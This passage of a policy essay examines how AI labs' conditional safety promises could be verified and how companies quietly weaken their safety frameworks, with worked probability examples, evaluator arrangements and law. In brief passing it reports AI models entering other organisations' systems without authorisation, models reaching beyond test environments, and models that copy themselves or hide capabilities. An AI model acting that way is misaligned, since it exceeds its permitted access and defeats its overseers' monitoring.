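Some people thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted her the day before the declaration. He thought the report's findings were unsurprising and very alarming, and backed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence.

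Zinner complained that readers had the declaration but not enough of the forecasts behind it. Anthropic had not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Across the whole assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

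Anthropic defends the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the material was commercially sensitive. This is a reasonable defence, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the race worse. It justifies withholding the evidence from rivals, but not keeping the decision inside the company. METR saw the private data and could publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic could let an evaluator with that access and freedom declare that a threshold has been crossed, and keep the right to disagree in public.

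The company deserves some credit for making this argument possible. It had to explain the 1.97 only because it had given METR its private figures. Even Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much it voluntarily revealed in August.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November OpenAI proposed a trigger for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

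To measure progress, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word before seeing it. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

If the model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A lower score means better prediction. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its own scores.

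Perplexity has three advantages as a trigger: it can be measured for any language model, it still works when models can complete every task on a list, and it doesn't require testers to judge what counts as dangerous. But scores are comparable only if all labs use the same text and count words in the same way. The text must also be new to the models, since a model that has memorised a passage predicts it very well.

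A lab that wanted to stay under a limit would be tempted to submit a version of its model that predicts badly, which is easy to do. A lab can also make a model much more useful, or more dangerous, through reinforcement learning or by giving it tools and more time to work, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI accounts for some of these problems by proposing to use perplexity alongside other tests (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would again require judgement.

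OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit, or said who would check the scores or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it. It argues for common rules by citing the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause. But a rival can't sign up to a limit without a number, and OpenAI has not said whether it would observe one if others refused. It could have made the offer more credible by naming a provisional limit for its own next model, the text outsiders would test it on, and the evaluator whose result would count.

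## How a lab can know what its rivals are doing

OpenAI's proposed limit would need somebody to check each lab's scores, and a promise that depends on rivals' safeguards needs somebody to check those safeguards. Once a rival has released a model, a lab can do part of this checking itself by buying access and testing which dangerous requests the model refuses. The rival's safety framework and system cards are also public, but they are the company's own account. A system card also describes the model as it was at release, so a lab has to retest a filter to know whether it still works later.

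Most of a rival's other conduct is hidden, including how it uses its models internally and how it secures their weights. Outsiders can estimate the size of its data centres from satellite pictures and power contracts, but they can't tell what it is training there or what precautions it takes.

A lab will therefore often have only a hint that a rival has dropped its safeguards, such as a rumour, a strange incident or one bad test result. A release clause has to specify how strong the evidence must be.

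### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a rival defects in 10% of periods, where a period might be a month. A monitor catches 80% of the defections and raises a false alarm in 10% of the periods in which the rival keeps its safeguards.

Over 100 periods, the rival defects in 10, and the monitor detects 8 of those defections. In the other 90 periods, it raises 9 false alarms. Only 8 of the 17 alarms are real, so after an alarm, a lab should put the chance of a defection at about 47%, even though the monitor is right in 89 of the 100 periods.

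If a second monitor with the same record works independently of the first, both raise the alarm in 6.4 of the 10 defections and in 0.9 of the 90 other periods. When both raise the alarm, the probability of a defection is therefore 6.4/7.3, or about 88%.

Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a defection by 0.8/0.1, or 8. If the rival defects in a share r of periods, the odds after n alarms are

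r/(1 − r) × 8ⁿ.

Nobody knows r for AI companies, and the answer depends on it a good deal.

| Independent alarms | Rival defects in 2% of periods | In 10% | In 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 47% | 84% |
| 2 | 57% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 91% | 98% | Over 99% |

OpenAI's clause requires rigorous confirmation and Anthropic's policy requires strong or clear evidence, but neither gives a figure. A 47% chance of defection should not meet either standard. A drafter can choose a figure by comparing the harm from two possible mistakes: dropping a safeguard when the rival has not defected, and keeping it when the rival has. If the first would do three times as much harm as the second, the clause should release the lab only when defection is more than 75% likely, which takes two alarms. If it would do nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%, which takes three.

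Two alarms independently confirm a defection only if they come from different evidence. If the second monitor repeats the first one's report half the time, the probability of a defection when both raise an alarm is only 59%.

Under the stricter rule, a lab that waits for both monitors will miss 36% of defections in the period when they happen, compared with 20% if it relies on one. But if a lab drops a safeguard because of a false alarm, its rival's monitor can correctly report a defection, and the rival is then free to drop its own. Suppose two labs that intend to keep their promises watch each other through one monitor each and act on a single alarm. The chance that neither gets a false alarm in a given month is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so their restraint lasts about five months on average. If each waits for two independent alarms, it lasts about 50 months.

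A clause that applies when *any* competitor defects is even more likely to be triggered by mistake. With five careful rivals and one monitor watching each, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month is 41%.

If the rival really has gone ahead, the lab loses something by waiting for a second alarm. On the earlier figures, going ahead is worth 10 a year to the lab if its rival does the same, and 2 if its rival holds back. After one alarm, acting a month sooner is worth about 0.5. But there is a 53% chance that the rival did nothing wrong, and if the lab acted and that came out, it would lose 5 in reputation, an expected loss of about 2.6. The lab would have to wait about five months to lose as much as that. Testing a rival's public model shouldn't take nearly that long. An audit of the rival's internal security might, and the lab would lose more by waiting if the rival was about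 to overtake it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access, and so could see much of what is otherwise hidden. In his September essay, Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to employees. They can also verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, which is what a rival would most like to know. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five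 years.

In October Anthropic gave METR similar access. Six of the nonprofit's staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Repeatable tests are especially important for a promise that depends on what rivals do, because they let different people check different labs in the same way.

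On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

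A rival will learn only what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised that they could publish "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people who said that by mid-October both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

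Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

Redactions like these harm a conditional promise less than they harm public understanding. A rival needs to know whether OpenAI still had a certain safeguard in place on a certain date, not what is in its training records, and an evaluator can often answer that without revealing secrets. Even after Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence in this autumn's assessment, METR could say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. But evaluators are now mostly asked to assess how dangerous a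 model is or how it behaves. A release clause would require a narrower statement about particular safeguards, repeated every month or so.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the final publication. But any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. A company's departure is important evidence for a rival whose promise depends on what that company does, so an evaluator should be free to announce that it has lost access.

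Labs also worry that evaluators will carry secrets from one company to another. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR (2026) already shares information about a developer's unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code name. Labs can still be compared under these precautions if separate teams check each one against the same written standard, since nobody then needs access to two labs.

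### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls over their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the other three. The Accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

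The Accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) listed the deadlines that the six companies have since accepted.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

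A rival should be able to find out fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. Learning what the auditor found will be harder, because the reports go to the company's own board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are internal too, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards.

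The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they adopted a common standard and let each auditor publish whether its client met it, the Accord would supply much of the evidence that a conditional promise depends on. It would still cover only six companies, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers.

The US government may learn things about AI companies that they don't learn about each other. An executive order that Trump signed this year invites developers to submit frontier models for voluntary review 30 days before release, according to The Next Web. An earlier draft, which he scrapped in May, proposed mandatory testing over 90 days. Rivals would learn the result of a review only if the government or the developer published it.

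### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if there is a possible systemic risk to investigate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

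The Commission must protect trade secrets, so a rival would normally learn little beyond the outcome of a case. A public finding against a developer would still be strong evidence, because the developer could not choose the evaluator or negotiate the terms.

The Commission assesses whether a company has complied with European law, though, and a company could comply while having weaker safeguards than a competitor. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, so it is debatable how far the Commission may examine a model that a company uses only internally. A case could also take many months, since the company has a right to reply. A lab can reasonably treat a Commission decision as enough to satisfy a release clause, but the clause shouldn't require one.

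### Incidents and insiders

Much of what the public knows about this year's accidents comes from the companies. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Such reports are valuable, but they are poor evidence of defection, because a lab that has kept every promise can still have an accident and one with no safeguards may go months without any.

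Treating a lab's own incident report as proof that it defected would also discourage reporting, because the report could release every competitor from its promise. A drafter could avoid this by excluding incidents that the lab disclosed promptly, unless an investigation found that it had abandoned a safeguard beforehand.

Some reporting is now compulsory. California requires developers to notify its emergency services office of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Only officials receive these reports. California's annual summaries, due to begin in 2027, will be anonymised, so rivals won't be able to tell which company had an incident.

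Washington has also taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei praised in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could help the two governments in an emergency, and might give American officials their first news of an accident at a Chinese lab. But a company couldn't justify dropping a safeguard by citing a confidential message between governments, and it couldn't verify one.

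Employees may know things that nobody has shown to an evaluator or an official. California protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a grave danger or a breach of the state's AI law to the authorities. Large developers there must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The European Union has extended its whistleblower protections to breaches of the AI Act. Neither regime gives employees a safe way to tell a competitor, so a rival would usually have to wait for a regulator or a journalist to investigate.

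A lab does best to treat a whistleblower's account as one warning sign, because the person may be mistaken or may have seen only part of what happened. But an insider and an evaluator usually rely on different evidence, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two auditors who have read the same documents.

Labs probably also hear a lot about each other from people who change jobs. Such information is a bad basis for a release clause, because a lab that acted on it would have to reveal somebody's confidential information or ask the public to take its word.

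### Verifying computing power and training

Researchers have proposed ways to check what a developer trains without relying on its word. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described a system in which AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that the run had produced those snapshots. Someone would also track who owned large numbers of the chips.

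Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one method misses a violation, another may still catch it. But some of the technology had yet to be built or tested under realistic pressure.

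These methods could show an inspector how much computing power a company had used and whether it had trained what it declared, so they would suit a shared limit on the pace of training. They would reveal much less about whether a filter reliably blocks questions about weapons, or whether staff monitor a model properly. A lab drafting a commitment now can't rely on these methods.

### Who should rule on an alleged defection

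A lab could collect all the available evidence and decide for itself whether a rival had defected, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allow, but it would probably declare a defection too readily. On the same figures as before, a lab that goes ahead gains 10 if the rival has defected, and loses 3 on balance if the rival has not and the mistake is exposed. The lab therefore does best to declare a defection whenever it thinks the chance of one is above 23%, even if it is sure that any mistake will be exposed. The public's threshold was 75% when a wrongful release did three times as much harm as a wrongful wait. A single alarm puts the chance at 47%, which is high enough for the lab to go ahead but too low to justify the release to anyone else.

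A competitor would also struggle to learn the facts, because no company will open its records to a rival and exchanging such details would add to the labs' antitrust problems. The accused company knows the facts but has a strong incentive to deny the charge.

A rival's embedded evaluator knows nearly as much as the rival does and has less to gain. But evaluators depend on the companies they examine for access and often for money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, and admitted when it announced the partnership that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). METR has acknowledged that the need for good relations with companies affected how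 it ran its pilot. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Disclosure helps outsiders judge how serious such ties are. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the nonprofit Transluce refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control, and publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their staff. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Those gifts would make Transluce an awkward choice to settle a dispute between the two companies, though they don't make its research unreliable.

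A public authority such as the Commission has no stake in either company and can compel answers. But it may be slow, and governments have their own interest in whose AI industry wins.

It would be better for one body to find the facts and another to rule on them. The accused lab's evaluator could report whether the safeguard was in place, and a small panel could then decide whether the findings met the terms of the clause. Commercial arbitration often uses a panel of three, in which each side names one member and those two choose the third. A common fund could pay the panel, so that neither lab was its client. The panel would need a deadline of a few weeks. The other lab should keep its own safeguard until the panel rules, since on the figures above a month's wait would do it little harm compared with a mistaken release.

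This arrangement depends on the rival's cooperation. A start-up or foreign developer outside any scheme has no evaluator in its offices and needn't answer a panel's questions, but the panel can still test any models the developer releases. For such rivals, a clause should apply only to what their public models do. It should leave the lab's own security and internal monitoring unchanged, because nobody could show what those rivals were doing in either area.

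## Open amendments and silent retreats

A lab that can't prove a rival has defected can get out of its promise more easily by rewriting it. Companies often have good reasons to revise a safety framework, since early versions included tests that nobody could run properly. But each company can change its own framework, so even a well-drafted trigger or release clause is of little use if the company can delete it shortly before it would apply.

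### A test for silent retreats

A silent retreat is a weakening that a company does not announce, does not explain, or presents as a clarification. Five questions help to find one:

1. Did the company announce that it had changed the policy?
2. Did it list this particular change where readers would look for it?
3. Did it explain the change?
4. Did it make the change well before the decision that the change affected?
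5. Did anybody approve it besides the people it relieved of a duty?

A weakening that the company failed to announce, list or explain is a silent retreat. A weakening that the company fully disclosed is open, but it is still suspicious if the company made it the day before a release or needed nobody else's approval. Announcing and listing are separate requirements because a company can announce a new version and leave one of the edits off its list of changes. Anthropic did this in October 2024, when its list of eleven notable changes omitted the new footnote on competitors.

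A correction brings the wording closer to what the company already meant and leaves the protection as strong as before. In a reinterpretation, the company starts to read the same wording differently. Schelling expected this excuse from a party that has decided to give way, and it is hard to detect because the text hasn't been edited.

Outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a change of substance, because only the company knows what it meant. In April 2026 Anthropic edited its automated-research threshold. It wrote on its public update page that neither of that month's two edits would "significantly change the substance of the policy", but wrote in the policy's changelog that the threshold edit "involves some substantive changes". The new test was probably easier to meet, so the edit wasn't a retreat, but people who read only the update page would have missed a real change.

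### Seven weakenings

The table applies the questions about listing, explanation and timing to seven changes. All seven came in new versions that the companies announced.

| Change | Listed? | Explained? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: evaluations every six months instead of three | Yes | Yes | After it had missed the old interval |
| Anthropic, October 2024: footnote on competitors | No | Only in the footnote itself | Before any rival had set it off |
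| Anthropic, March 2025: no duty to define the next level's evaluations | In the policy, but not on the website | Yes, in the policy | Seven weeks before its first model under ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, April 2025: no persuasion category | Yes | Yes | One day before it released its o3 model |
| OpenAI, April 2025: less testing of fine-tuned models | No | No | One day before it released o3 |
| Anthropic, May 2025: narrower security standard | Yes | Yes | Eight days before its first model under ASL-3 |
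| Anthropic, July 2026: fewer staff see the full risk reports | Yes | Yes | About a month before its next risk report |

Most of these changes weakened the commitments openly. The footnote on competitors and the change to OpenAI's testing were silent retreats, and so was the March 2025 change for anyone who relied on the website.

### Anthropic's early revisions

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed its first policy. Its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit. Some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step. The policy also required tests designed to show that a model's scale was a factor of six below the danger point, and in one area the company had not designed its tests to do this.

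The new policy relaxed two of these requirements, doubling the interval to six months and replacing the factor of six with informal estimates. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led staff to test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses voluntarily. But it extended the interval by three months after missing a deadline by three days, when a two-week grace period would have solved the problem it described.

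In the same revision, under a heading that begins with "Clarified", Anthropic said it had removed a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic stated the removal plainly in the text, but anyone who skimmed the headings would have thought the company had given nothing up.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, and recorded the change in the policy's changelog. The commitment had made the company write the tests before it had a commercial reason to make them easy. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider "the whole list of Capability Thresholds whenever we upgrade our safeguards". It argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. That may be true, but the company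 could have promised to write the test for each capability in advance.

The entry on the company's website called the March revision "minor updates" and described the new promise without mentioning the one it replaced. The site links to redlines (copies with the edits marked) for version 2.2 and for each small revision in spring 2026, but not for the March 2025 version.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to guard against. The amendment widened the exclusion to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee acting alone. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

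Anthropic listed this change, published a redline and gave its reasons. It argued that the danger from chemical and biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The argument is flawed because a single employee could give everybody an unguarded model by putting the weights online. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would cause.

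The timing is the larger problem. Anthropic may have reached its view of the change months before, but outsiders had eight days to object and no reason to think objecting was urgent, since the website called the change "a minor revision".

### Revisions in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, then revised it four times in just over four months. Among other changes, the July revision made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public risk report. It also let a report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to add late developments at short notice.

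Anthropic also changed its promise to share the complete reports with all staff who hold ordinary clearance. It now promises to share them with "at least 200" employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, which is reasonable for a firm with valuable secrets.

However, the policy uses those readers as a check. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits too much for the public to judge the risk. Anthropic's leaders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether it omits too much, and the policy relies on employees who have seen the full text to object if that decision is wrong. Under the new rule, fewer employees can read the full text and raise such objections, and management chooses who they are. The changelog doesn't mention this effect.

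Some entries are too short to show whether a rule became stricter or looser. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers had to compare the two versions to find out which models, if any, the threshold no longer covered.

Anthropic has also strengthened the policy publicly. In late April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers, and it promised the Trust regular briefings. These changes took some control away from the executives who had proposed them. The company had earlier given employees more ways to report breaches of the policy, but it adopted those rules internally in February and published them on 24 March. Few people would object to such a delay when the new rules are better for staff, but a company could hide a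 weakening of its policy for just as long.

The best record of changes covers Anthropic's least binding promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists each old goal beside its replacement, with dates and reasons. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", and readers can use the updates to check whether it has done so.

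- On 5 May the company moved a deadline for studying extremely secure computer networks from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had put the staff on more urgent security work, and that it had come to doubt such networks were feasible within a year or two.
- In October it reported that it had broadly met the new deadline, but had given little attention to the physical security controls it had also planned.
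- On 19 October it retired a set of alignment goals due on 1 October. It admitted that it had tested its arguments for the models' safety less thoroughly than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks had found nothing that other reviews missed.

These changes openly weaken the commitments, and the reasons given are specific enough to dispute. The last came 18 days after the deadline, which is late for an explanation of why the company had fallen short.

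The archive also contains an edit that Anthropic called a clarification. The company publishes a constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, and had promised to update the public text "within 90 days of relevant internal updates". Since July, the 90 days have started when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new version. If training and testing that model takes four months, the public could wait seven months instead of three. The edit meets the definition of a silent retreat because Anthropic called it a clarification, though it is a mild one, since anyone can compare the two texts.

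### OpenAI's unlisted edit

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version has three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI's framework had covered persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs, including through conversation. OpenAI announced that it would instead address this risk through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. This was arguably a mistake, because those measures mostly apply after a release, but OpenAI made the change openly.

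OpenAI reclassified some of the autonomy risks as "research categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* described these as areas that people understand poorly or can't yet test well, including models that copy themselves or hide what they can do. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium risk levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the new version, argued that these levels had helped people think about how capable each model was, though it conceded that they might seem to have no function, since every good model would be at least Medium. Dropping them relaxed no important safeguard, but outsiders could no longer watch a model's rating rise before it reached High.

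The testing commitment is a clearer case. In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as on ordinary models. Fine-tuning is extra training for a narrow purpose, and testing a fine-tuned model shows how dangerous it could become if somebody trained it for misuse. In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, noticed that the new text required these tests only for models whose weights OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI had left the change out of its published list. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were needed, but complained that the company had not been clear about abandoning them.

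OpenAI might have defended the change, since a user who can't get the weights can't freely retrain the model. But it left readers to find the change for themselves, and the timing was poor because the company released o3 under the new framework the next day.

### A rewrite with a model waiting

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after first concluding that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again, to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Axios reported that most of the existing document dates from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

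OpenAI started rewriting its rules when it knew which of them would bind its next model. The changes it has described so far make the rules stricter, though loosening them at that point would have been alarming. OpenAI also had little choice but to revise them, because the 2025 text had put off specifying safeguards for Critical models.

Many of the new practices are not yet part of a published policy. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework "to codify these practices". Until OpenAI codifies them, it can drop a practice without amending anything, and a watchdog comparing versions of the framework would see no difference.

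### Google, xAI and the people who compare versions

Google's best-known retreat came in February 2025, when it removed from its AI Principles a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The accompanying blog post, co-written by Demis Hassabis, said that Google had updated its principles and referred to a global competition for leadership in AI, but it didn't say that the list was gone. Journalists discovered the removal by comparing the old and new pages.

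A company can also retreat without editing anything. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published its framework in August. Until then, the draft stayed on its website, but it covered only unspecified future models.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that monitors AI companies' policy pages for edits, drew attention to the missed deadline. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had taken down a list of voluntary commitments the company had made to the Biden White House in 2023. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would make this clearer on its site. This kind of monitoring is good at catching deleted text and missed dates, but it can't detect when a company reinterprets an old sentence or its staff stop maintaining a safeguard.

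### Who may change a framework

Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for California and the EU, each set out how the company may amend it.

| | Anthropic's RSP | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change? | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior safety, security, compliance and legal staff, or executive leadership |
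| Who approves it? | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal department runs the process; two boards or board committees see material changes "for oversight" |
| When does the public see it? | By the day it takes effect | Within 30 days after a material update |
| What must the log contain? | The differences from the previous version | Changes and justifications |

Anthropic's procedure gives more protection before a change. Its board has to approve the change, and nobody can apply a new version in secret. But the company can publish a change on the morning it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The Trust can advise against a change but can't block it. The policy doesn't require the log to give reasons, although Anthropic has usually given some.

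OpenAI promises to give reasons only for rule changes it considers material, and it can give them up to a month after the change. In that month it could release a model under the new rules. OpenAI's document doesn't say that the boards can reject a change. Google's published framework says even less about who decides on changes.

None of these procedures applies when a company reinterprets its policy without editing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and nothing requires the company to publish them, so a reader could follow every edit to the text and still not know how the company now interprets it. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

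### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eleven minutes of Anthropic's sales at this spring's rate.

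Under the law, a developer can weaken its framework without giving advance notice or getting outside approval. But developers must comply with their frameworks, so one that no longer wants to keep a promise has a legal reason to amend it openly instead of quietly breaking it. The duty to comply also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less in the first place.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year and republish them after any material modification, but it didn't require them to justify the change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

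The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its requirements go further than California's. Signatories must keep a changelog of how and why they updated their framework, with a version number and date for each update. Within five business days of confirming an update, they must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office could see a company weaken its commitments when the public could not.

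Meta refused to sign the Code when it appeared in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Whether the law reaches the voluntary policies

The companies have mostly kept their voluntary policies separate from these duties. In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 "in separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework serves as both its framework under the California law and its public summary under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains a separate document for OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires.

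The companies' promises about rivals are mostly in the voluntary documents. If OpenAI deleted the requirement in its Preparedness Framework to stay more protective than a careless rival, it could argue that it had not modified its legal framework and so did not have to justify the change to California.

That argument might fail. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as the documented protocols a developer uses to manage catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to largely fit that definition. OpenAI's two documents are also connected. The governance framework says that together they describe the company's practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. A change to the appendix could therefore change how the governance framework works without changing its text. No court has ruled on these questions.

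California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that described a serious weakening of its voluntary policy as a clarification might break that rule. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could easily defend calling a change "minor" as a matter of opinion.

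The law has had one visible effect on content. The EU Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI, which removed the subject in April 2025, covers it again in its compliance document. The coverage is weak because OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release, and has not set levels of danger for manipulation, though it has for the other risks. Williams and Freund point out that voluntary frameworks also shaped the law, serving as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and Europe. Companies that weaken their frameworks may therefore weaken the next law too.

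### Notice before a weakening

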